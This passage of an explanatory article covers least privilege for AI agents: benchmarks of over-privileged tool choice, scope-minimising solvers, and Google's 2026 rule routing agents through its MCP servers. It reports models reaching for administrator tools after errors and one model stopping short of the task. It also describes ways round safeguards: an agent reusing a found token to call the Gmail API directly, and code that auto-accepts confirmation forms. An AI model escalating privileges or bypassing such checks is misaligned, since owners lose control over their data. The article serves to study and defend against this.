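| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude's low figures have a different cause from Kimi's. Claude usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. Many owners would prefer an unfinished task to a rewritten database, but they would still have to finish the task themselves. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should also measure wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users, and note that researchers have not agreed on criteria for doing so.

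The instruction generally reduced over-privileged choices more than the labels did, probably because it included a direction to retry. But the labels' content also mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the cost in the labels with a typical response time, over-privileged choices didn't fall significantly in any model and rose in two.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose going further and charging the agent for the authority it holds. The agent would start with a few permissions and could borrow more, within limits set by its owner. Each borrowed permission would use up a budget minute by minute until the agent returned it or the loan expired. The budget would refill slowly, and the software that issues the permissions would withdraw them all if it ran out, whatever the model did. The price per minute would be

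price = s × Σ h·w

where the sum covers the borrowed permissions. The weight w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h rises when the agent keeps asking for more. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a combination it must never hold, such as private data, material from strangers and a way to change or publish things.

In the paper's example, a coding agent must repair a program in a public repository. Permission to read the code costs 1.5 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then adds permission to write, which brings the combined price to 14 units a minute. It returns both permissions after another six minutes, for a total of 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If the agent had borrowed both from the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have paid 12 units a minute, or 240 units.

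Nobody has tested the full proposal, and a model might ignore the prices. The experiment with labels suggests that showing prices would mostly delay a model from using stronger tools unless it was also told to avoid them. The enforced budget and the expiry dates seem more dependable because they don't rely on the model's preferences.

### Computing the scopes for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the choice of scopes to ordinary software. MiniScope works between the agent and services such as Gmail:

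1. Before any task, it uses each service's documentation to record which scopes allow which operations. A scope that allows everything another scope does, and more, goes above it in a hierarchy.
2. The owner makes a request, and the agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to use.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. It counts the scopes the owner has already approved as part of the set.
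4. The owner sees any additional scopes and can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks every call against the approved scopes and attaches the real token only to permitted calls. The agent never holds that token.

The third step is an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices. Let x(v) be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

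Σ cost(v)·x(v)

on the condition that, for every operation in the plan, it selects at least one scope that allows that operation. The cost of a scope is based on the number of operations it allows. A simpler program could take the narrowest scope for each operation and combine the results, but this doesn't always give the best total. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can get their permission from more than one branch of the hierarchy.

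An agent that needs to read a message and save a draft reply could use either gmail.modify alone or gmail.readonly and gmail.compose together. If, to use invented numbers, gmail.modify allows 35 operations, gmail.readonly 20 and gmail.compose 8, the solver selects the pair because its total of 28 is lower. The agent can then do both tasks but can't put received mail in the trash.

Adding up the operations each scope allows can lead the solver to the wrong choice when scopes overlap. Suppose instead that gmail.modify allows 27 operations, and that gmail.readonly and gmail.compose have three operations in common. The pair then allows only 25 different operations, but the sum is still 28, so the solver picks gmail.modify and the agent gets two operations it doesn't need. Zhu and colleagues let developers change the formula the solver minimizes, and counting each operation once would solve this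 problem.

Counting operations also ignores how much data each one can reach. The calendar.events.owned scope covers only the user's own calendars, while calendar.events also covers shared ones, but MiniScope treats the "owned" scope as broader because it works with more operations. Similarly, drive.file allows much the same actions as full Drive access but only on selected files, and the number of files matters far more to most owners than the number of operations.

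To test MiniScope, the researchers had a language model invent requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Outlook, Slack and Dropbox. When they asked language models to choose the scopes, proprietary models matched the answer from MiniScope's solver in 70 to 83 per cent of cases and open models in 20 to 34 per cent. Because the solver's answer was the standard, the comparison can't show whether its choice was best for the owner. MiniScope made the agent only 1 to 7 per cent slower. The researchers also used the solver to identify six over-privileged deployments among real connectors.

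In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the owner had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the type of user. The lower rate seems tolerable, but at 60 per cent many people would probably stop reading the requests.

MiniScope can't check whether the plan is good. If the model interprets "clear these out of my way" as permanent deletion, the solver correctly outputs full Gmail access as the permission the plan needs. The owner then has a chance to notice that a tidying job has become a request to delete mail. Unlike Progent and PAuth (Sharma and colleagues), MiniScope doesn't check recipients or amounts.

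### Tasks with more than one minimal grant

MiniScope, FORTIS and ToolPrivBench assume that one can say which of two sufficient grants is smaller. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this assumption against Google's and Microsoft's tables of the permissions for each operation. For nearly a third of the Microsoft tasks, no single grant was the smallest.

Xu's definitions need only a few symbols. M(s) is the set of operations that scope s allows. A grant F is a set of scopes, and it allows every operation that at least one of them allows:

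A(F) = ⋃ M(s), for all s in F

A task T is the set of operations it requires, and A(F) is the set of operations that a grant F allows. F is sufficient if it allows every operation in the task (T ⊆ A(F)). It is minimal if it is sufficient and no other sufficient grant G allows only part of what F allows (A(G) ⊊ A(F)).

Imagine a provider with three scopes, and an agent that only has to list this week's appointments:

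- M(calendar) = {list events, change events}
- M(read-all) = {list events, read mail, read files}
- M(everything) = {list events, change events, read mail, read files}

Each scope is sufficient on its own. The "everything" scope isn't minimal, because "calendar" allows only part of what it does and still covers the task. But "calendar" and "read-all" are both minimal, since neither includes all the permissions of the other. The "calendar" scope lets the agent move an appointment by mistake, while "read-all" lets it see private mail and files.

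Whether the calendar scope or the read-all scope is smaller depends on what the owner counts. The calendar scope allows two operations, one of which makes changes, while the read-all scope allows three, none of which make changes. Someone whose mailbox holds medical letters might choose the calendar scope, and someone with a complicated schedule and nothing private might choose read-all. The provider could remove the need to choose by adding a fourth scope that only lists events, which both scopes already allow.

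An agent that needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's database service, can use either of two scopes. The "bigquery" scope allows 286 operations in 10 services, while "cloud-platform.read-only" allows 565 in 27. By Xu's count, the first scope allows more operations that change something, 144 compared with 61.

Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in Microsoft's and Google's tables, then computed every minimal grant for each task. No single grant was the smallest for 29.8 per cent of the 493 Microsoft Graph tasks under delegated permissions for work accounts, and for 30.7 per cent of the 450 under application permissions. The rate for personal accounts was 33.3 per cent, based on only 24 tasks. Google's rate was 3.2 per cent of 2,822 tasks, and Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes.

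Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. To edit a message in a Teams channel, an app can hold one minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. A test that checks only whether the agent chose a minimal grant would score both choices as equally correct.

Tests often avoid such cases by ranking permissions on a scale. FORTIS uses five levels, from observing to administering, and its researchers designed the options so that each task has one correct answer. Microsoft publishes a four-level scale, but in the two main groups of Graph tasks, that scale gives the same level to 67 to 74 per cent of competing pairs. In one tied pair, one permission reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses to which apps send requests) and the other reaches 11. The scale also gives the same level to 61 per cent of pairs in which one grant contains the other, so most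 of these ties occur because the scale is coarse.

Xu's percentages describe the companies' tables, not the work that agents do. Nobody observed agents doing these tasks, and no public record shows how often owners ask for each kind of operation. If most requests involve reading mail and checking calendars, the rate in practice could be far above or below 30 per cent. The tables also leave out limits on particular files or mailboxes, such as those that drive.file or Exchange's management scopes provide. Including them could only increase the number of grants that can't be ranked.

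### Six models choose from a list

Xu also tested six leading models, each from a different company, on 285 of the Graph tasks. For each task, the model received a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and others broader. It had to pick the one that gave the least additional authority.

The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions, but did less well at choosing among the minimal grants. Xu compared the options on four measures of risk: the number of operations, the number of operations that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant included administrative functions. The models picked a grant that was lowest, or tied for lowest, on all four measures in 66.7 per cent of decisions.

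Some of the other third were not mistakes, because a list doesn't always contain a grant that is smallest on every measure. But in 22.1 per cent of decisions, another grant on the list was no larger on any of the four measures and smaller on at least one. Nearly all of these poor choices were still minimal. A grant with 355 endpoints can be minimal alongside one with 11 if the smaller one allows something the larger one doesn't.

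In a separate experiment where every option was minimal, models picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9 per cent of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. An owner could then decide whether to worry more about changes or about private data, whereas the model can only guess which matters more to the owner.

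### One step at a time

In Xu's test on 23,448 synthetic workflows, requesting scopes one step at a time rarely gave a program more access than planning the whole task first would have. Each workflow had two to eight operations within a single Google service. A program that always took the narrowest sufficient grant for the next step ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5 per cent of cases. A program that took the widest minimal grant at each step exceeded the whole-task minimum in 5.5 per cent of cases.

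This supports requesting permissions incrementally, as Google and the Model Context Protocol recommend, because the agent would seldom end up with more than a careful planner would have chosen.

The result doesn't cover tasks that combine several services, or Microsoft 365, where competing minimal grants are much more common. It also concerns only one task at a time, so scopes can still accumulate across tasks. The program chose the narrowest grant at every step, which the models in Xu's other experiments often failed to do.

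### Why models do better with a list

Xu's experiments and ToolPrivBench set different problems, which may help explain why a model in the first picked a minimal grant 99 per cent of the time, while one in the second used an administrator's tool after a single error. The models Xu tested had an explicit instruction to minimise authority, a complete list of workable answers and nothing else to do. The agents in ToolPrivBench had a task to finish, and the tools they should have used kept failing.

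Xu's larger grants may also have been easy to recognise. Where the original tables didn't supply enough, Xu made more by adding one permission to a minimal grant. A model could reject these by noticing the extra name, without knowing much about what the permissions allowed. A deployed agent has to write its own request, and it could ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist.

Models also chose well in the other experiments when the situation was simple. In OverAct, they called hardly any unneeded tools when requests were precise. In FORTIS, they failed to choose the right skill in 17 per cent of cases or fewer when requests were clear. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors from ToolPrivBench, two small Qwen models used a broad tool in only 8.1 and 6.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 70 and 88 per cent when errors occurred. Models therefore seem able to recognise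 the narrower option, but often stop choosing it when a request is vague or a tool fails. This is an inference, because no study has run both kinds of test on the same models.

If this is right, an agent should choose its grant before it starts work, from a list computed by ordinary software. The software would then issue a token for that grant alone. If the agent later tried to use a stronger tool, the server would refuse or the agent would have to ask the owner for a new grant. The connector could also retry calls that fail with temporary errors, and report an error to the model only after several attempts had failed. This would take a few lines of code and would remove the most common trigger for the broad choices in ToolPrivBench.

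## Google's 2026 rule that agents use its own servers

Until now, the developer of a connector has decided which tools the model gets. On 24 November 2026, Google announced that it would make much of that decision itself for agents working in its services. From 1 February 2027, its terms require AI agents to reach Gmail, Drive, Calendar and its other office programs through MCP servers that Google runs or through a Google command-line tool.

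The servers and the command-line tool both became generally available on the day of the announcement, according to Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026). The servers cover eight products and suit assistants that run in the cloud. The command-line tool suits agents that type commands on a computer, as Summer Yue's did. Google emailed everyone with an active developer project for these products, according to Lane's *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP* (2026). Developers had 69 days from the announcement to comply.

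### Which programs the rule covers

The rule is in a new addendum to Google's terms for developers. According to the text quoted in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026), it applies to any tool that "is or is driven by" an AI agent or model. Smith thinks this plausibly includes a personal script that passes someone's inbox to a language model. Because the rule depends on whether a tool involves a model and not on how much access it has, a nightly backup program with no AI in it can carry on as before, even with full access to the mailbox.

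Developers decide for themselves whether to declare their program an agent. The addendum forbids disguising an agent, and Google can restrict a tool's access or suspend the developer's account for breaking either rule.

### How a request passes through Google's servers

An agent that uses the Gmail server goes through these steps:

1. The developer registers the agent with Google and ticks a box labelled "Use this client for an AI-powered agent".
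2. The user signs in and approves the scopes on the usual consent screen.
3. The agent's software connects to the Gmail server, which gives it a list of tools. The server rejects programs that act for a signed-in user if their developers haven't ticked the box.
4. The model calls a tool, and the server carries out the operation in the mailbox.
5. If Google considers the call sensitive, the server first returns a form that asks a person to confirm it.

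If an app also has features that don't involve AI, Google tells the developer to register the agent separately. As a side effect, the agent can have fewer scopes than the rest of the app, and the user should be able to revoke the agent's access without disconnecting everything else.

The declaration isn't required for domain-wide delegation, in which an administrator lets a program's own account act as any user in the organisation. Developers can't tick the box for such accounts, so the servers accept them without it. The administrator's settings determine what these accounts may do, but the servers still ask for confirmation of sensitive calls.

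### What the servers allow and omit

The table combines Smith's comparison of the tools, published two days after the announcement, with the scopes in Google's setup guide.

| Server | What its tools can do | What they leave out | Scopes in the setup guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search and read threads, create and list drafts, apply labels, move mail to trash or spam | Sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts, except for partners; filters, settings, downloading attachments, alerts about new mail | gmail.readonly, gmail.compose |
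| Drive | Search, read, download, copy and create files, and upload new versions | Moving, renaming, sharing, trashing and commenting | drive.readonly, drive.file |
| Calendar | List, search, create, change and delete events, suggest times, answer invitations | Creating or sharing calendars, changing settings | Three scopes that only allow reading |

Some of the omissions would prevent accidents. The Drive server has no tool for sharing, so an assistant asked to share a boiler manual with a plumber couldn't accidentally make the whole household folder public, but it couldn't share the manual either.

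Other omissions can cause new mistakes. Smith points out that if the owner asks for changes to a draft reply, the agent has to write a second draft and leave the first in the mailbox. An owner in a hurry might then send the wrong one.

Some of the servers' tools need broader scopes than the setup guide requests. The Calendar server can delete events, but the guide requests only permission to read them, so an agent set up from the guide should get an error if it tries to delete one. Moving mail to the trash requires gmail.modify, which the guide doesn't request either. A developer who wants these tools has to add the broader scopes, while one who only wants summaries doesn't need them, or even gmail.compose. The rule leaves this choice to the developer, so least privilege still depends on which scopes the app requests.

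The guide's choice of document permissions is less careful. It lists both "documents.readonly" and "documents", although the second already includes read access and also allows editing. An agent that only has to summarise a lease doesn't need edit access.

### A token that can do more than the tools

The Gmail server had no public tool for sending at launch, but the scopes in its setup guide include gmail.compose, which also allows sending. The next table compares what an agent granted the guide's two Gmail scopes can do through the server with what any program could do by sending the same token to the Gmail API, the interface that apps have used until now.

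| Action | Through the Gmail server at launch | Through the Gmail API with the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bank's messages | Works | Works |
| Save a reply as a draft | Works | Works |
| Send the reply to the wrong Anna | No public tool | Works |
| Erase an unfinished draft | No tool in Smith's list | Works |
| Move received mail to the trash | Should fail, because the token lacks gmail.modify | Fails for the same reason |

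The server therefore prevents a mistaken email only if the agent has no other way to use the token. When an assistant runs in the cloud, the company's software normally holds the token and the model can only call the tools, so the limit should hold unless a developer adds another route. An agent that runs commands on its owner's computer is harder to confine. If it can find the token there, it can write a few lines of code that call the Gmail API directly.

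Google will discourage agents from calling its APIs directly after 1 February, but it may not block them. *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026) quotes Google as saying that "technical enforcement begins" on that date. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* (Faisal, 2026) and Smith's article both explain that Google will hold agents that call the APIs directly to its lowest usage tier, although Faisal's introduction says that Google is shutting off direct access. The lowest tier allows 5,000 requests a day, and an agent can send a private document to a stranger with a single request.

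Google could enforce the tool list by having the Gmail API refuse tokens from any program registered as an agent, since it already records which programs are agents. An agent that found its own token would then be unable to use it to bypass the list and reach the mailbox, unless the developer had failed to declare the program as an agent.

### Sending arrives within three days

When Smith wrote on 26 November, Google's documentation said that the tools for sending "require partner access and aren't generally available". The next day, Kowalski reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (2026) that the Gmail server had added seven mailbox tools, including those for sending, replying and forwarding. Kowalski also describes how calls count towards a project's free quota, which suggests that the new tools are open to ordinary developers as well as partners.

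This removes one of the developers' main complaints. It also shows how an agent's tool list can grow without a new decision by the account owner. Google presents automatic improvements as an advantage for agents that look up the available tools each time they run. Suppose an owner connected an agent on 25 November, when it could only save drafts, and approved the gmail.compose scope. If the new sending tool accepts that scope, as the Gmail API does, the agent could start sending on 27 November without another consent screen.

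The owner approved a request that mentioned sending, so Google wouldn't be exceeding the grant. But an owner who had watched the agent for two days could reasonably have concluded that it only wrote drafts. The agent's developer can prevent the change by giving the model a fixed set of the server's tools and reviewing new ones before adding them. Google's confirmation form might also stop the first email.

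### Google's case for the rule

Google's case starts from a difference between agents and ordinary apps. It says its older APIs were designed for "deterministic app calls", where the code fixes in advance what the app does. Someone who approves such an app once has a fair idea of what it will do next month. A model chooses its steps during the task, so the same approval covers actions that neither the user nor the developer expected. One-time consent is therefore too weak a control, and something has to check the agent while it works.

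The experiments on tool choice support this argument, since models often switched to broader tools after a temporary error that nobody could have foreseen at the consent screen. If every call passes through Google's servers, Google can log it, apply the administrator's policies and ask for confirmation. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents the servers as part of a unified set of security controls for companies that use agents.

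Google also plans to add two limits that its scopes lack. According to Faisal, approvals will be able to expire after a set time, and users and administrators will be able to block outside agents from particular Gmail messages and Drive files. A user could then hide medical letters from an assistant that reads the rest of the mailbox, but would have to think of everything worth hiding, including letters that haven't arrived yet. Listing what the agent may see would be safer, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued for permissions in general.

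Once companies have the data, the addendum also requires them to process it only for tasks the user has authorised and to delete it when the user disconnects. The deletion requirement covers copies that remain after a token is revoked, but it depends on the company complying.

Developers may also benefit. Google says the servers help streamline its app reviews and the outside security assessments, but it gives no figures for the saving.

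Google could have put the same checks into its existing APIs, where they would cover every token, instead of requiring agents to use separate servers. One likely reason it didn't is that older apps can't show a confirmation form, so they would stop working whenever the API returned one. But Google could have applied the checks only to apps registered as agents and still let developers use the full set of operations.

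### The developers' objections

The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the change could make it harder to build agents that use their business data.

The absence of some functions can be seen as a safety feature, but it can also obstruct legitimate work. For example, a company may have spent months building an agent that files finished reports in the right folder and shares them with a team. The Drive server can create the reports but can't file or share them. After 1 February, the company would have to leave those steps to a person or break Google's terms.

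Smith reports that the addendum also lets Google set a 30-day limit on how long companies keep indexes, user profiles and similar material built from a customer's data. Under that limit, an assistant that answers questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild its index every month. This reduces how much a thief could steal from the assistant's company, but the assistant has to reread the whole archive for each rebuild.

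Some of the omissions make agents use up their quotas faster. The free tier allows each project 5,000 requests a day per product, and Faisal quotes Google as saying that more than 99 per cent of active developers stay within this limit. That figure describes developers' current use, and agents may need more. For example, the Gmail server can't alert an agent to new mail, so an agent that has to respond quickly must keep searching for it.

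If each search counts as one request, checking a mailbox every five minutes takes 288 requests a day, and the free tier would cover 17 mailboxes. Checking every minute takes 1,440 requests a day, so it would cover only three. The free tier is ample for a personal agent but not for a small company with a few hundred customers.

Larger users will pay from 1 April 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the price as $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. At that rate, checking one mailbox every five minutes would cost about $10.50 to $52.50 a year. A company that charges $20 a month could afford this, but a free assistant might have to shut down.

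Reports disagree about whether paying customers keep their free allowance. Faisal says Google will charge only for use above it, while gabrielanhaia says paying customers are charged from the first call. The allowance is at most 5,000 requests a day for each product, worth $0.50 to $2.50. That hardly matters to a large company, but a project slightly over the limit could owe up to about $900 a year instead of almost nothing.

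The fees could also encourage developers to make fewer, larger requests, which might reduce how often an agent opens private messages. But if a server offered one tool that changed a single message and another that changed a thousand, the second would be cheaper to use and more dangerous.

### Partners and Google's own assistant

Before the 27 November change, large companies could offer more than small ones. Smith notes that Anthropic already advertised a connector that could send, reply to and forward emails, and move and trash Drive files. An independent developer whose users had approved the same scopes could only save drafts through the public server. Google hadn't said how a company could qualify as a partner.

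Google can reasonably want to know a company before trusting its agent to send mail. A partner programme could check whether the company's software shows the user who will receive a message before sending it, keeps access tokens away from the model and handles mistakes properly. But the programme protects users only if its criteria concern safety. If Google keeps the criteria secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is choosing careful partners or commercially useful ones.

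The rule may also favour Gemini, Google's assistant, which competes with the agents that must now use the servers. Parekh calls the rule a toll gate, and the newsletter's illustration shows Gemini "already inside" while other companies' agents queue to pay. Google hosts the data, sets the prices, chooses the tools and decides which agents to trust. Thota and Calder say Workspace has 4 billion users, so a competitor can't easily tell its customers to move their mail elsewhere.

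Gemini would have some advantage even without the rule, because Google already stores the owner's mail and using Gemini doesn't send it to another company. Having one fewer copy is a security benefit for the owner. Anthropic's early access to the sending tools is evidence against the idea that Google simply wants to keep rivals out, because Claude is one of Gemini's main competitors. Parekh sees the rule more as an opening offer in a negotiation over who gets paid than as a way to keep rivals out.

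Even so, a rule can both protect users and help Google. This one would look much more like a safety measure if Gemini also had to ask for confirmation before the same actions, respect the same blocks on messages and files, and keep its indexes no longer than competitors may. According to Faisal, the planned blocks apply to "outside agents", which suggests that they may not limit Gemini. An agent that empties a mailbox does the same damage whoever built it, so safety would not justify exempting Gemini.

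### Asking a person to confirm

The confirmation forms add a check on one particular action, such as an email to Anna in accounts, which scopes can't provide. WorkOS had objected that the Model Context Protocol gives servers no standard way to ask for confirmation. Google uses elicitation, the protocol's general method for requesting information from a user.

The server controls when the confirmation form appears, so the form doesn't depend on the model's memory. If Yue's agent had used a server that treated moving mail to the trash as sensitive, the agent would have received a confirmation request even after losing her instruction to wait.

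However, the form reaches the user through the agent's own software, and the answer returns the same way, so the server can't easily distinguish a person clicking "accept" from the program doing so automatically. A developer who found the forms annoying could write code that accepts them all. When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to answer, so its developer has a particular reason to do this.

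People also approve most of the requests they see. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. It found separately that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. These figures come from programmers, who can often undo a change to their code. People might be more careful with email, but no comparable figure is available yet for Google's forms.

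A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose an assistant asks before sending each of 3,000 emails, ten of which have the wrong recipient, and the owner approves 93 per cent. The 210 refusals could include all ten mistakes. But if the owner clicks without reading, about nine of the ten mistakes go through. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to put some wrong recipients among the ordinary requests and count how many people approve them.

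Narrower permissions make confirmation prompts more useful by reducing their number. An assistant with read-only access has no changes to confirm. If an assistant sends 30 emails a day and 27 go to people on an allowlist, it could ask about only the other three, and its owner is much more likely to read three prompts than 30.

Confirmation prompts work less well for bulk actions. One form can't clearly show 300 messages to be moved to the trash, and 300 separate forms would be worse. For bulk deletion, a read-only agent with a separate deletion program remains the better choice.
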